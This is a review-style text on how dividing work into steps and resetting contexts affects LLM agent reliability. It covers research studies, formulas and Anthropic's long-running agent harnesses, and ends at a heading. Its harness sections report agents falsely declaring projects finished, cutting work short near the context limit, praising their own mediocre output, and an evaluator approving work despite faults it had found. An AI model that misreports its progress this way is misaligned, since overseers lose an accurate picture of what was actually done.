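Some attempts at the Tower of Hanoi also failed despite small steps. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning models failed at the puzzle only because the full solution was too long to write. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves, then started a new call from the position reached. They tried 3 to 10 disks, ten times each. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, which take 255 moves. This was little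 better than in the earlier study they were replicating, where models had to write the whole solution at once.

A version with two instances of the model did worse. They took turns, shared a memory and worked out the current position from each other's latest moves. They began to struggle at four disks, which take only 15 moves. In most runs they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

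The set-up differed from the successful ones in several ways:

| | Stepwise replication | Million-move system | Single moves in the LEAD study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | gpt-4.1-mini | o4-mini and others |
| Moves per call | A fixed number | One | One |
| Winning strategy in the prompt | None described | Yes | Yes |
| Voting | None described | Until one answer leads by three | None in the basic form |
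| Result | Failure from about 8 disks | 20 disks solved | At most 8% errors on any move, up to 12 disks (o4-mini) |

The missing strategy is probably the most important difference, though no experiment has changed it alone. Without a strategy, the model has to work out a plan from the middle of the game on every new call. Meyerson and colleagues avoided this by putting the rule for the next move in every prompt. The loops in the dialogue also fit this explanation, because two instances with no shared plan can undo each other's moves without breaking a rule.

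The lack of voting may also matter, because even a model that gets 99% of single moves right would finish 255 moves without an error only about 8% of the time. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the failures come partly from the model's reasoning, not just the length of the output. Their results support this for a model that has to plan the moves and carry them out, but they don't show that a model with a known plan would fail.

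The same study shows that the number of moves is a poor guide to difficulty. In a river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat, and nobody may be left with someone else's partner unless their own is there. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved versions with 100 pairs and up to 200 moves without splitting the task. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. If a harness builder set the step size by counting moves, the harness would split the long version, which the model can already solve, but not the short one it struggles with.

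### Dividing up a tax decision

In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, Santos (2026) varied the step size on a task closer to office work. The model had to decide how value-added tax applies to a sale, often one between two countries. This takes five decisions: what kind of goods or services are involved, which country's rules apply, what the rate is, whether an exemption applies, and whether the customer has to account for the tax instead of the supplier. The last decision depends on the other four.

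The harness gave the five decisions to one, two, three or five workers. Each worker was an instance of the same low-cost model with its own instructions and only the information it needed. The tools, checks and output formats stayed the same. Santos also tested a single agent that did the whole job without this harness. Every arrangement handled 40 invented cases five times, and a program supplied the correct answers:

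| Arrangement | Correct (%) | Tokens per case | Median seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent without the harness | 75.5 | 11,899 | 11.8 |
| One worker for all five decisions | 72.0 | 11,317 | 12.1 |
| Two workers (two decisions, then three) | 83.0 | 14,590 | 15.8 |
| Three workers (one, one, then three) | 83.0 | 13,591 | 16.7 |
| Five workers | 77.0 | 15,845 | 18.4 |

As the steps got smaller, the errors moved to later decisions. With one worker, 23 of the 56 wrong runs first went wrong in the choice of country. With five workers, only 6 of 46 did, but 39 went wrong at the last decision, where a worker had to combine records it hadn't produced. The two best arrangements both kept the last three decisions together. This suggests that where a harness divides a task may matter more than how many pieces it creates.

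The evidence that a medium step size is best is weak. Two workers beat five by 6 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 12.5. Santos had decided in advance that a medium size would have to clearly beat both extremes, and neither did. The two-worker version's gain over the single agent could also come partly from using more tokens. When a longer prompt brought the single agent's token use closer to the two-worker version's, it scored 76.5%, and the remaining gap of 6.5 points could be due to chance. Santos estimates that a conclusive test would need about 90 cases.

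In an early version of the harness, the worker that made the last decision needed the invoice amounts, but its specification didn't include them. It got them only if an earlier worker happened to pass them on. With two workers this didn't happen, and every case that required an amount failed. Santos corrected the specification and reran the main experiment, and the table shows the corrected results. Anyone who splits a task can leave out a necessary input at any boundary between steps, so more boundaries mean more chances to make this mistake.

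### What one false record does

In a separate test, Santos replaced one decision in each case with a wrong one in the correct format, including a plausible but wrong reference to a tax rule. This is how accuracy changed, in percent:

| Arrangement | Normal | With one false record | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent without the harness | 75.5 | 56.0 | 19.5 |
| One worker | 72.0 | 40.5 | 31.5 |
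| Two workers | 83.0 | 34.5 | 48.5 |
| Three workers | 83.0 | 34.5 | 48.5 |
| Five workers | 77.0 | 31.0 | 46.0 |

The arrangements with several workers lost the most. The harness checked only each record's format and its consistency with the rule it cited, so most false records passed, and later workers treated them as facts. In about 78% of cases the false record had been replaced by the end, but the replacement could also be wrong, and other workers had often already used the false one. The single agent's smaller loss is partly due to the design, because Santos changed its record only after the agent had written the rest of its answer.

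The same could happen in the dishwasher manual if separate calls extracted the facts for section 7, drafted the instructions and wrote the safety warning. If the later calls also included the engineers' notes, the model could at least detect a wrong fact from the first call, although the experiment didn't test this.

Lost calls did much less damage than false records. When Santos made a worker time out, most arrangements kept roughly their normal accuracy. The single worker's accuracy rose from 72% to 88%, apparently because the harness made it restart the whole case and kept an attempt that passed the checks. This used about 2.9 times as many tokens. This unplanned finding from a small study suggests that repeating a large step with a good check can sometimes work better than dividing it.

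All of these results come from one model and 40 artificial cases with fixed rules. The task is also very different from writing a long text, because each decision is a short record with a single correct answer.

### Too many subtasks in robot training

Yin, Woo and colleagues (2026) ran a larger sweep in *StructRL*, training a model to control a robot in 16 simulated kitchen tasks. The subtasks determined when the model received rewards during training, in addition to the reward for finishing the whole task. They weren't separate calls to the model.

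One task was to put chicken and a vegetable in a bowl and the bowl in the fridge. A coarse version rewarded these three results. A finer one also rewarded the robot for grasping each object, and the finest tracked small changes in the distance between the gripper and the object. The researchers trained a separate model for each level of detail:

| Average subtasks per task | Tasks completed (%) |
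|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2 |
| 1 | 45.9 |
| 2.4 | 49.1 |
| 5 | 50.4 |
| 10 | 46.6 |
| 14 | 44.1 |
| 29 | 43.6 |
| 52 | 37.6 |

Success rose as the number of subtasks increased to five, then fell, and the finest division did worse than no division. Yin and colleagues found two causes for the decline. More subtasks meant more total reward for partial work. With 14 subtasks per task, capping this total raised success from 44.1% to 47.7%. Finer division also rewarded movements before they had achieved anything. With five subtasks, shifting the rewards to an earlier point in the same movements lowered success from 50.4% to 47.4%.

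A harness that splits a text has no equivalent of the total reward, so this curve can't predict the best size for a section of a manual. The timing problem has a loose parallel in completion tests. A test that only checks whether section 7 contains numbered instructions can pass before the section explains how to put the filter back. Tests that show real progress may become harder to write as steps get smaller.

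### Splitting only the steps that fail

The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) concludes that no depth of splitting suits every task. Chen and colleagues report that harnesses that split tasks more aggressively don't always do better, because the detailed guidance may not match what a step turns out to need. They also describe a study of well-defined data tasks in which models either planned everything at the start and replanned only when necessary, or reasoned before each action. The two approaches were about equally accurate, but planning at the start used a third to a half as many tokens.

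A harness can also start with large steps and split only those that fail. *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early version of this method for language models. The harness first asks the model to do the whole task. If the model reports that it has failed, another call divides the task into a few steps, typically three to five. The harness handles each step the same way, dividing it further only if the model fails at it, up to a fixed depth.

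In one example, the model has to put a clean mug on a desk in an unfamiliar simulated house. It fails, so the harness divides the task into finding a mug, cleaning it and putting it on the desk. If the model can't find a mug, the harness divides only that step, into searching the countertop and searching the cabinet. The plan records whether all the steps are necessary or one success is enough, so the model doesn't search the cabinet if it finds a mug on the countertop. Someone writing a fixed plan would have to guess in advance how hard the mug is to find.

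Prasad and colleagues tested ADaPT with GPT-3.5 on household tasks, online shopping and a game about crafting objects from recipes. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

| Method | Household | Shopping | Crafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous attempt | 43.3 | 32.0 | 19.0 |
| Fixed plan, then one attempt at each step | 43.3 | 17.0 | 27.0 |
| Repeated attempts at the whole task | 47.8 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
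| Repeated attempts with notes on earlier failures | 57.5 | 35.0 | 32.0 |
| ADaPT | 71.6 | 44.0 | 52.0 |

The fixed plan did worse than no plan on shopping, so splitting a task in advance can do harm. Retrying gained little or nothing, so extra attempts alone don't explain ADaPT's advantage. Some of the gain may still come from more attempts in total, because ADaPT can try many subtasks while the other methods repeat the whole task three or four times. The shopping test used only 100 requests, and GPT-3.5 is now a very old model.

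With this method, the harness divides a step only after detecting that it has failed. In ADaPT, the model judges its own success, and Prasad and colleagues found that its judgments closely matched the real results in their tests. But the false tax records passed their checks, and LEAD accepts a wrong move if all the first answers agree on it.

Later systems use other signals to decide when to split. In *TaReD* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model judges before each step whether it can carry out that step directly with the available tools. The harness sorts the tools into a tree, from broad functions down to single operations, and the model explores only the relevant branches. It divides a step that is still too complex, but can keep several tool calls in one step if they are simple enough. When a step fails or its result is uncertain, the step above it can repair the work or change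 the plan.

On AppWorld, a benchmark of complex tasks that require many tools, TaReD's completion rate was up to 40 percentage points higher than those of the methods it was compared with, which included ADaPT. TaReD also changes how the model finds its tools, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the rule for splitting.

Two other designs split off or repeat only the parts of a task that can stand alone. In *When to Use Subagents* (2026), the harness estimates which pieces of work depend on each other, and hands one to a separate agent only if a single link connects it to the current work. If that agent fails, the harness adds a record of the failure to the history before trying again. *Runtime-Structured Task Decomposition for Agentic Coding Systems* (2026) describes a harness that saves each result once it passes a check. After a failure, the harness repeats only the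 failed subtask, whereas a fixed sequence would also repeat every subtask after it.

For the manual, the writer could request sections 5 to 8 in one call and test each one. If only section 7 fails, the writer keeps the other three and requests section 7 again in a new chat. If it fails again, it's worth checking whether the engineers' notes explain how to refit the filter, because smaller steps won't supply a missing fact. If the notes do explain it, the writer can divide the section into removing, cleaning and refitting the filter, and include the full notes with each request.

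## When splitting beats one continuous context

A handoff note can't contain more information about a task than the conversation and files it was written from. This is the main theoretical argument against splitting, and it holds under its assumptions. Splitting can still work better if the model uses a long context poorly, or if the split adds something new, such as a check or extra computation.

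Most research on this question compares a single agent working in one context with a multi-agent system, in which several agents send each other messages. The agents are usually instances of the same model, so a message between them serves the same purpose as a handoff note.

### What a handoff can lose

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, derive the argument from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything in the single agent's context, and $M$ the message that a second agent receives. The message depends only on $C$, so

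$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

Here $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Summarising $C$ can lose information about the answer but can't add any.

The argument also applies to error rates. The single agent could write $M$ to itself and use the same method as the second agent to get an answer, so it would be right just as often. It might do better with a method that uses details missing from $M$. The lowest achievable error rate with $C$ is therefore no higher than with $M$.

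Suppose the engineers' notes mention that an older version of the dishwasher's lower filter turns the other way. If the handoff note leaves this out because section 7 doesn't need it, a new chat can't include it in section 16, however good the model is. The writer can avoid this by attaching the original notes to every request, but the new chat still has no more information than the old one had.

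*PACE* (2026) gives two conditions for the argument to apply in practice. Both systems must have the same total number of reasoning tokens, and the single agent must not reason worse as its context grows. The second condition often fails, as the experiments with padded contexts showed. Tran and Kiela allow for this by writing $\tilde{C}$ for the part of the context that the model uses effectively. The inequality guarantees that $C$ is at least as informative as $M$, but not that $\tilde{C}$ is. A good short note can therefore be more useful than a long context that the model uses badly.

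Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove a more general result. They treat a workflow as a network of decision makers who exchange messages and may receive information from outside, such as a search result. Let $E$ be all the outside information and $V(E)$ the lowest average loss that an ideal decision maker with all of it could achieve. Then for any network,

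$$\text{average loss of the network} \geq V(E)$$

They also work out the cost of each handoff for a standard way of scoring probabilities, the logarithmic loss. If a chain passes on the messages $M_0, M_1, \dots, M_n$, the lowest achievable loss rises by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(Y; M_{i-1} \mid M_i)$$

Each term is the information about the answer that one message has and the next lacks. No term can be negative, so the losses add up along the chain. Another agent that only rereads the same transcript can't lower the limit, but a test program or a database can, because it adds information.

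Ao and colleagues illustrated this with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. On its own, gpt-4.1-mini got 90.7% right. A relay of two agents got 41.2%, one of three got 43.5%, and one of five got 22.5%, which is no better than guessing. A relay of three agents that used probabilities for the answers got 75.2%. The theory doesn't predict how steep the drop will be. A relay that copied every question word for word would lose nothing, so the low scores mainly reflect how much information these particular messages left out.

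In a separate test on a synthetic knowledge base, the model answered 24.3% of questions correctly without a lookup tool and 82.7% with one, which shows the value of new information. But giving it Wikipedia for the original 200 questions lowered its score from 90.7% to 87.2%. Extra information wouldn't hurt an ideal decision maker, but it can distract a real model.

The coding company Cognition made a more practical objection in 2025. As Santos summarises it, multi-agent designs are fragile because they scatter context and implicit decisions across agents. An agent that writes part of a program makes many choices that nobody requested, and another agent may make different ones without either noticing. In Chacón Sartori's experiment, for example, one half of a Python class used lists and the other used dictionaries. A specification can prevent such conflicts only for decisions that somebody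 thought to include.

### Comparisons with equal thinking budgets

Multi-agent systems often use far more computation than the single agent they're compared with. Santos cites Anthropic's report that a research system with several agents beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal benchmark, but used about 15 times as many tokens. This result can't show whether the improvement came from dividing the work or from the extra tokens.

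Tran and Kiela gave one agent and five multi-agent designs the same limit on thinking tokens. The questions, such as where the founder of a certain company was born, required several linked facts. In the sequential design, a planner divides a question into ordered steps, each worker gets an equal share of the token budget, and another model call combines the results. In the parallel design, the workers answer separate subquestions at the same time. In the debate design, two agents answer independently and then criticise each other's answers.

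The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over two sets of questions and four models: Qwen3-30B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential | Parallel subquestions | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 37.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.8 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.0 |

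The models hardly reason with 100 tokens, so the first row means little. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent scored about four points or more above both designs that split the question. With 10,000, the debate scored nearly as high as the single agent, but it doesn't split the work, because both agents get the whole question.

The token limit was a maximum, and the single agent usually used less of it than the sequential design did. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote roughly twice as much visible reasoning in the sequential design as it did alone. The sequential design also sometimes lost correct answers in handoffs. On 124 questions, the single agent was right and the sequential design was wrong, and on 23 of these the correct answer appeared in the sequential design's reasoning but not in its final answer. On another 72 questions, only the sequential design was right,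 often because it had considered more possibilities.

These questions are short, so a long context is unlikely to hurt a single agent's performance on them. To make the context harder to use, Tran and Kiela replaced randomly chosen tokens with a blank marker or with other random tokens. They tested Qwen3-30B with a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens. The single agent did better when 30% of the tokens were replaced, the two systems were close at 50%, and the sequential design did better at 70%. But when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent stayed ahead. The experiment confirms that a sequence of steps can do better when the context is degraded enough. It doesn't show when an ordinary long task reaches that point, because a context that grows during work differs from one with randomly corrupted words.

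Anchan and Sen (2026) report in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* that Kim and colleagues (2025) found multi-agent designs helped on some kinds of task but lowered performance by up to 70% on sequential planning, where each decision depends on earlier ones. Kim and colleagues also developed a formula to predict when adding agents would help, but it explained only 37% of the variation in results on new data.

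### Automatic teams and an expert's division

Voting on whole answers is another strong alternative to splitting, because it uses more computation without dividing the task. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared voting over five answers with six frameworks that automatically design teams of agents. They reported each system's cost but did not make the budgets equal. With GPT-5, voting did better in 19 of 24 comparisons on four standard tests, and the five exceptions were all on advanced maths.

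The table shows GPT-5's accuracy in percent and the total cost of each run. It includes a fifth test about share trades, which Jwalapuram and colleagues designed to suit several agents. The framework in each row is the one that did best on that test, a choice that nobody could have made in advance:

| Test | Vote of five answers | Best automatic framework |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 87.4 ($46) | 87.0 ($39) |
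| Advanced maths | 33.9 ($116) | 38.2 ($1,288) |
| Software repairs | 57.1 ($286) | 56.0 ($227) |
| Research in a document collection | 83.9 ($67) | 81.6 ($126) |
| Share trades | 57.0 ($478) | 63.0 ($910) |

Other frameworks cost more and did worse. On the science questions, the most expensive one cost $832 and got 85.2% right. These costs include the search for a good team design, and a user would pay part of that search cost only once.

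The frameworks' poor results are weak evidence against splitting, though, because many of the teams hardly split anything. With GPT-5, the agents in one framework agreed immediately on more than 90% of the questions. Half of another framework's 14 final designs ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers, which repeated the work of the five-answer vote, sometimes at a much higher price.

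An expert's division of the share-trade task raised GPT-5 from 57.0% to 96.5%. Each problem contains daily share prices and lists of purchases and sales by up to six investors. The model has to work out which investor could first, or last, have reached a certain profit. The expert's system does this in separate steps:

1. One call extracts the investors' names, the profit target and the rule for choosing the winner.
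2. For each investor, another call finds the relevant trades and prices in the long tables.
3. A further call receives only those details and calculates the price the investor would have needed.
4. An ordinary program compares the results and picks the winner.

The program also decides which call happens next and handles the investors in parallel. The whole run cost $555, only 16% more than the vote. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, accuracy rose from 26.1% to 36.1% and the cost fell from $14.60 to $5.19. GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 22.1% to 22.6%, because it still made too many mistakes finding the data and calculating. If a model fails at a step even with a short, clean context, removing other text won't help much.

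The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fresh contexts, because the expert also supplied the method and moved the final comparison into a program, and nobody tested a single call with the same instructions and program. It's also unclear how long the contexts were, because the paper gives an average of about 4,300 tokens for the problems in one place and more than 50,000 for the price data in another. The result does show that a well-designed split can be far better than asking for the same answer five times.

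### Weighing a growing context against handoffs

In October 2026, Anchan and Sen published a model that includes both the accuracy lost in a long context and the information lost at a handoff. They measure a step's reliability by its log-loss, $g = -\ln(\text{probability of success})$. For rare failures this is almost the same as the failure rate, so a step that fails 1% of the time has $g \approx 0.01$. Log-losses add up, so if they total $G$ over a task, the chance of completing it is $e^{-G}$.

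The model assumes a chain of $L$ elementary steps with these properties:

- Steps fail independently of each other, and a single failure ruins the task.
- A longer context can make a step less reliable but never more reliable.
- The context starts with $c_0$ tokens and grows by $k$ tokens at every elementary step.
- A handoff replaces the accumulated context with a summary of $s$ tokens and adds a fixed loss $h$, which can't be negative.
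- Both systems get the same number of thinking tokens for each elementary step.

One continuous context then has a total log-loss of

$$G_{\text{one}} = \sum_{t=1}^{L} g(c_0 + kt)$$

Now let the step size be $m$, meaning that a context covers $m$ elementary steps before a reset. If $m$ divides $L$ exactly, there are $L/m$ contexts, and all but the first begin with a summary:

$$G_{\text{split}} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} g(c_0 + ki) + \left(\frac{L}{m} - 1\right)\left(h + \sum_{i=1}^{m} g(c_0 + s + ki)\right)$$

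Splitting is better when $G_{\text{split}} < G_{\text{one}}$.

If context length doesn't affect accuracy, all the elementary steps are equally reliable, and handoffs bring losses with no benefit. One continuous context is then at least as good for a task of any length, which agrees with Tran and Kiela and with Ao and colleagues. If $g$ rises linearly with context length, $G_{\text{one}}$ increases roughly with the square of the task's length, while $G_{\text{split}}$ increases only in proportion to it. Splitting is then better for any sufficiently long task, however large the loss from each handoff.

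The third possibility is that accuracy declines for a while and then levels off. In that case, splitting is better on long tasks only if the savings within one fresh context can add up to more than $h$. A single elementary step may save too little to offset its handoff, even though several steps together save enough. In one example that Anchan and Sen calculated, resetting after every elementary step never beats one continuous context, but resetting after every two does for any task of 28 or more steps.

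The model also explains some apparently conflicting results. Anchan and Sen discuss a theorem by Tang and colleagues (2025) that the relative advantage of several agents over one grows without limit as a task gets longer. The theorem assumes that several agents answer every step, with no adjustment for the extra answers, that the single agent's accuracy doesn't fall with context length, and that nothing is lost at a handoff. The advantage therefore comes from repeated attempts, and the theorem implies nothing about whether a reset helps.

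### A ledger with twenty transactions

Anchan and Sen illustrate the model with an agent that goes through a ledger, one transaction per elementary step. The instructions take 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary has 300. They chose the other values to be plausible without measuring them:

$$g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005\,c, \qquad h = 0.02$$

At transaction $t$, the single context has $1{,}000 + 400t$ tokens, so $g = 0.007 + 0.002t$. The first transaction fails about 1% of the time, the 22nd about 5% and the 100th about 19%. For 20 transactions, the log-losses add up to

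$$20 \times 0.007 + 0.002 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 20) = 0.14 + 0.42 = 0.56$$

The chance of getting all of them right is $e^{-0.56}$, or about 57%.

With a reset after every five transactions, the first context has a log-loss of $5 \times 0.007 + 0.002 \times 15 = 0.065$. Each of the other three has the same loss plus 0.0075 for reading the summary and 0.02 for the handoff, or 0.0925. The total is $0.065 + 3 \times 0.0925 = 0.3425$, so the chance of success is about 71%.

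Using the same formula for other step sizes gives these chances of success:

| Transactions per context | 20 transactions in total | 100 transactions in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.5% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 66.6% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 70.9% | 16.1% |
| 5 | 71.0% | 16.2% |
| 10 | 67.4% | 12.1% |
| 20 | 57.1% | 5.0% |
| 100 | – | 0.002% |

With 20 transactions, a reset after every one is slightly worse than no reset at all. For that smallest step size, Anchan and Sen calculate that splitting wins when

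$$L > \frac{2(h + \lambda s)}{\lambda k}$$

where $\lambda$ is the slope of $g$, here 0.000005 per token. The right-hand side is 21.5, so single-transaction contexts win from 22 transactions on. Contexts of five transactions need fewer handoffs, and by the full formula they already win at eight.

The best step size balances two costs. The growing context adds an average of about $\lambda k m/2$ to the log-loss of each transaction, and the handoffs add about $h/m$. In a long task, the sum is smallest at

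$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{\lambda k}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.04}{0.002}} \approx 4.5$$

For a task of limited length, the paper replaces $k$ with $k - 2s/L$ because the first context doesn't have to read a summary. With 20 transactions, this gives 4.65 per context, so four and five are about equally good. The best step size grows with the square root of the handoff overhead, so the overhead has to quadruple for the step size to double.

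For the dishwasher manual, suppose that each section already in the chat adds 0.001 to the log-loss of the next one, and that each handoff adds 0.05 (both figures are invented). The best step size is then $\sqrt{0.1/0.001}$, or ten sections per chat. If a better list of settled terms and facts cuts the handoff loss by three quarters, the best size falls to five. Better handoff notes therefore improve an existing split and also make smaller steps worthwhile.

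Very small steps need almost perfect handoffs because the success rate can't exceed $e^{-(L-1)h}$, even if the model makes no other mistakes. A million elementary steps therefore require a handoff loss of about one in a million or less. Meyerson and colleagues could achieve this on the Tower of Hanoi because each call received the complete position of the disks instead of a summary.

### Testing the predictions

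Anchan and Sen tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, on a harder kind of ledger with the model set to low reasoning. Each ledger started with a balance of 50,000. Some transactions released a hold or reversed a payment from 3 to 12 transactions earlier. These were listed with only a code for the earlier entry, so the model had to find the amount in its context or in the handoff note. The split system covered five transactions per context, and its notes listed the balance, all open holds and the last twelve transactions.

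The single agent got 2.7% of transactions wrong with under 2,000 tokens in its context and 71% wrong with more than 36,000. Its error rate rose much more steeply than in the invented example.

Anchan and Sen measured the handoff loss less directly. On 100 separate ledgers, the model worked through twelve transactions and then did the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once from a note. It got 5.2% wrong in the conversation and 2.0% wrong from the note. The note had an advantage because it was much shorter, so they corrected for the difference in length. After adding the chance of copying the balance wrongly, they estimated a handoff loss of 0.036.

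With these measurements, the model predicted that splitting would start to win at 10 transactions. The researchers then compared the predictions with results on 100 ledgers of each length. They left percentage fees out of the main score, because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong too. The table shows the percentage of ledgers without an error in the other transactions or in the balances copied into notes, and the percentage that ended with exactly the right balance:

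| Transactions | Predicted, one context | Predicted, split | Observed, one context | Observed, split | Right final balance, one context | Right final balance, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46 | 61 | 50 | 69 | 49 | 64 |
| 50 | 1 | 27 | 6 | 24 | 4 | 18 |
| 100 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 10 |

The split system did better than the single agent at every length, and none of the three differences is likely to be due to chance. The predictions for the split system were within 9 percentage points of the results. They are a more meaningful test than the single agent's predictions, which used error rates from the same runs they were predicting. The researchers also settled the details of their analysis only after all the runs were complete.

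The test didn't include any ledger short enough to check whether one context really wins below 10 transactions. The predicted crossover is also uncertain, with a plausible range from 6 to 27, and the estimate for the handoff loss is compatible with zero or with a loss several times as large. Since the split system always used five transactions per context, the formula for the best step size remains untested. (It gives 4.8 with the measured values, but the researchers had chosen five beforehand.)

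Some of the single agent's failures came from a limit of 512 generated tokens per call. The single agent wrote more reasoning as its context grew, so it reached the limit in 5.1% of its calls, compared with 0.13% for the split system. When the researchers kept only the ledgers on which neither system had reached the limit, the split system still did better at all three lengths, although only 12 of the longest ledgers remained. In the full test, even the split system got the right final balance on only 10% of the longest ledgers, which had 100 transactions, so resetting the context wasn't enough to make the model reliable.

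The result also depends on the task and on what counts as a failure. In an earlier trial, the same model answered short arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. It calculated the wrong number about 6% of the time with the longest text and 5.5% with none, so a reset could hardly have improved its arithmetic. But the share of replies without the required answer line rose from 0 to 25.5%. The instruction to include that line was at the top of the context, far from the question. Repeating it next to the question might fix this without a reset, though Anchan and Sen didn't test that.

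### What splitting costs in tokens

Splitting a task can use more or fewer tokens than one continuous context, depending on how often the model rereads the same text. In Anchan and Sen's test, the single agent read about 2 million tokens for each 100-transaction ledger, because every call included the whole conversation so far. The split system read about 200,000.

The savings in reading came with extra writing on the shorter ledgers. These are the tokens each system generated per ledger:

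| Transactions | One context | Split, without handoff notes | Split, with handoff notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 806 | 770 | 1,611 |
| 50 | 2,873 | 2,001 | 4,797 |
| 100 | 10,046 | 4,078 | 10,195 |

Notes made up more than half of the split system's output on the longer ledgers. At 100 transactions, the two systems wrote almost the same amount in total, because the single agent's reasoning had become much longer. Both had the same thinking limit per transaction, but the notes didn't count toward it, so the split system used some extra computation on the shorter ledgers.

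The cheapest way to write the manual is with a single request, in which the model reads about 2,000 tokens of instructions and notes and then writes all twenty sections. If each section had a new chat with the same material, the model would read 40,000 tokens in total. With twenty requests in one chat, it would read about 300,000, because each request includes the sections finished so far, at roughly 1,400 tokens each. Attaching all the finished sections to every new chat would require about as much reading, so attaching a short list of shared facts instead saves money and context space.

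## How stronger models change the need for splitting

The best step size depends on how quickly a model's accuracy falls as its context grows, which varies between models. A harness that suits one model can therefore waste time and money on its successor. Engineers at Anthropic had this problem with a harness for building web applications. They adapted it to three Claude models in turn and published what they removed.

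### One feature per session

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes the first version and the failures that led to it. When Claude got only a short request, such as to build a copy of the claude.ai website, it often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. In the next session, Claude had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the basic application working again. Compaction didn't prevent this, because the summary it produced didn't always contain clear instructions. Later in a project, Claude would start a new session, find that many features already existed, and declare the whole job finished.

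The harness begins with a session called the initialiser, which has its own prompt. It expands the request into a list of features, writes a script that starts the application, creates a progress file, and saves the first version in git, a program that records changes to files. For the copy of claude.ai, the list had more than 200 features, such as letting a user type a question, press enter and see a reply. Each entry started as "failing" and could include steps for testing it. The engineers stored the list as JSON, a strict data format, because their models were less likely to overwrite it, according to the conference site AI Engineer (2026).

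Every later session starts in a fresh context, reads the progress file and the git history, builds one feature and updates the notes. It also has to leave the code tidy and free of major bugs so that the next session doesn't begin with repairs. The list addresses both of the original failures by giving each session only one feature to build and by showing that the job isn't finished while any entry is still failing.

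### Wrapping up near the context limit

Resets were essential for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in this harness, because it began to wrap up its work too early as it approached its own estimate of its context limit. Anthropic calls this "context anxiety", and it is a different problem from the loss of accuracy in long contexts. A model with this problem could write sixteen good sections of the dishwasher manual and then reduce the last four to a paragraph each, even with plenty of room left.

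Compaction wasn't enough to keep the model from stopping early. The engineers say this is because only a reset gives the model a clean start. That is plausible, but they give no figures for how often the model stopped early with either method. Resets also make the harness more complicated and use more tokens and time.

When Anthropic ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the habit was gone. *Scaling Managed Agents* says that the resets "had become dead weight". Because the harness stayed the same, the change must have come from the model. But Opus 4.5 still needed other parts of the harness. According to Anthropic's 2025 account, it couldn't build a production-quality application from a short request when compaction was its only way to keep working across several context windows.

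### Separate evaluators and agreed criteria

The 2026 version added an independent check, because agents tend to praise their own work even when a person can see that it's mediocre. An engineer at Anthropic first tried this on web design. One instance of Claude wrote a page, and another opened it in a browser, graded its design, originality, craft and functionality, and wrote a critique to guide the next version. The cycle ran for 5 to 15 rounds and took up to four hours.

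The grades usually rose and then levelled off, though the engineer sometimes preferred a middle version to the last one. Even the first drafts, written before the evaluator had given any feedback, were better than pages that Claude wrote without the criteria, so part of the improvement came from the specification. A phrase in it about "museum quality" also unintentionally made the designs look more alike.

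A separate evaluator can still be too lenient. In early runs, it found real faults but then justified approving the work anyway, and it rarely tested unusual cases. Over several rounds, the engineer read its logs for judgments that seemed wrong and revised the prompt. This was still much easier than making a model critical of its own work.

To build whole applications, the engineer combined three roles:

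- The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. It leaves out detailed technical instructions, because a mistake in them would spread to everything that depends on them.
- The generator builds the application in sprints, taking one feature at a time from the specification.
- The evaluator uses the running application as a person would and grades each sprint. If any grade is below its threshold, the sprint fails and the generator gets a list of faults.

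The planner's specification was too general to test directly, so the generator and the evaluator negotiated a contract before each sprint. The contract for the level editor of a video-game maker, for example, had 27 criteria. The agents exchanged these contracts as files. With Opus 4.5, they worked in one continuous session with compaction and no context resets.

The engineer also used the game maker to test the whole design, giving the same one-sentence request to the harness and to a single agent. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its characters didn't respond to the controls because the code that defined the characters wasn't properly connected to the code that ran the game. The harness expanded the request to 16 features over ten sprints and produced a game the engineer could play. That game still had faults, such as a wall too high to jump over, and the harness cost more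 than 20 times as much as the single agent.

This was one run of each system, and the person who judged them had designed the harness. For the same money, the engineer could have run the single agent 20 times and kept the best program, or given it the planner's specification and let it work much longer, but reports neither comparison. The result shows that the complete harness can produce a much better application, but not how much the sprints contributed.

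### What the next model made unnecessary

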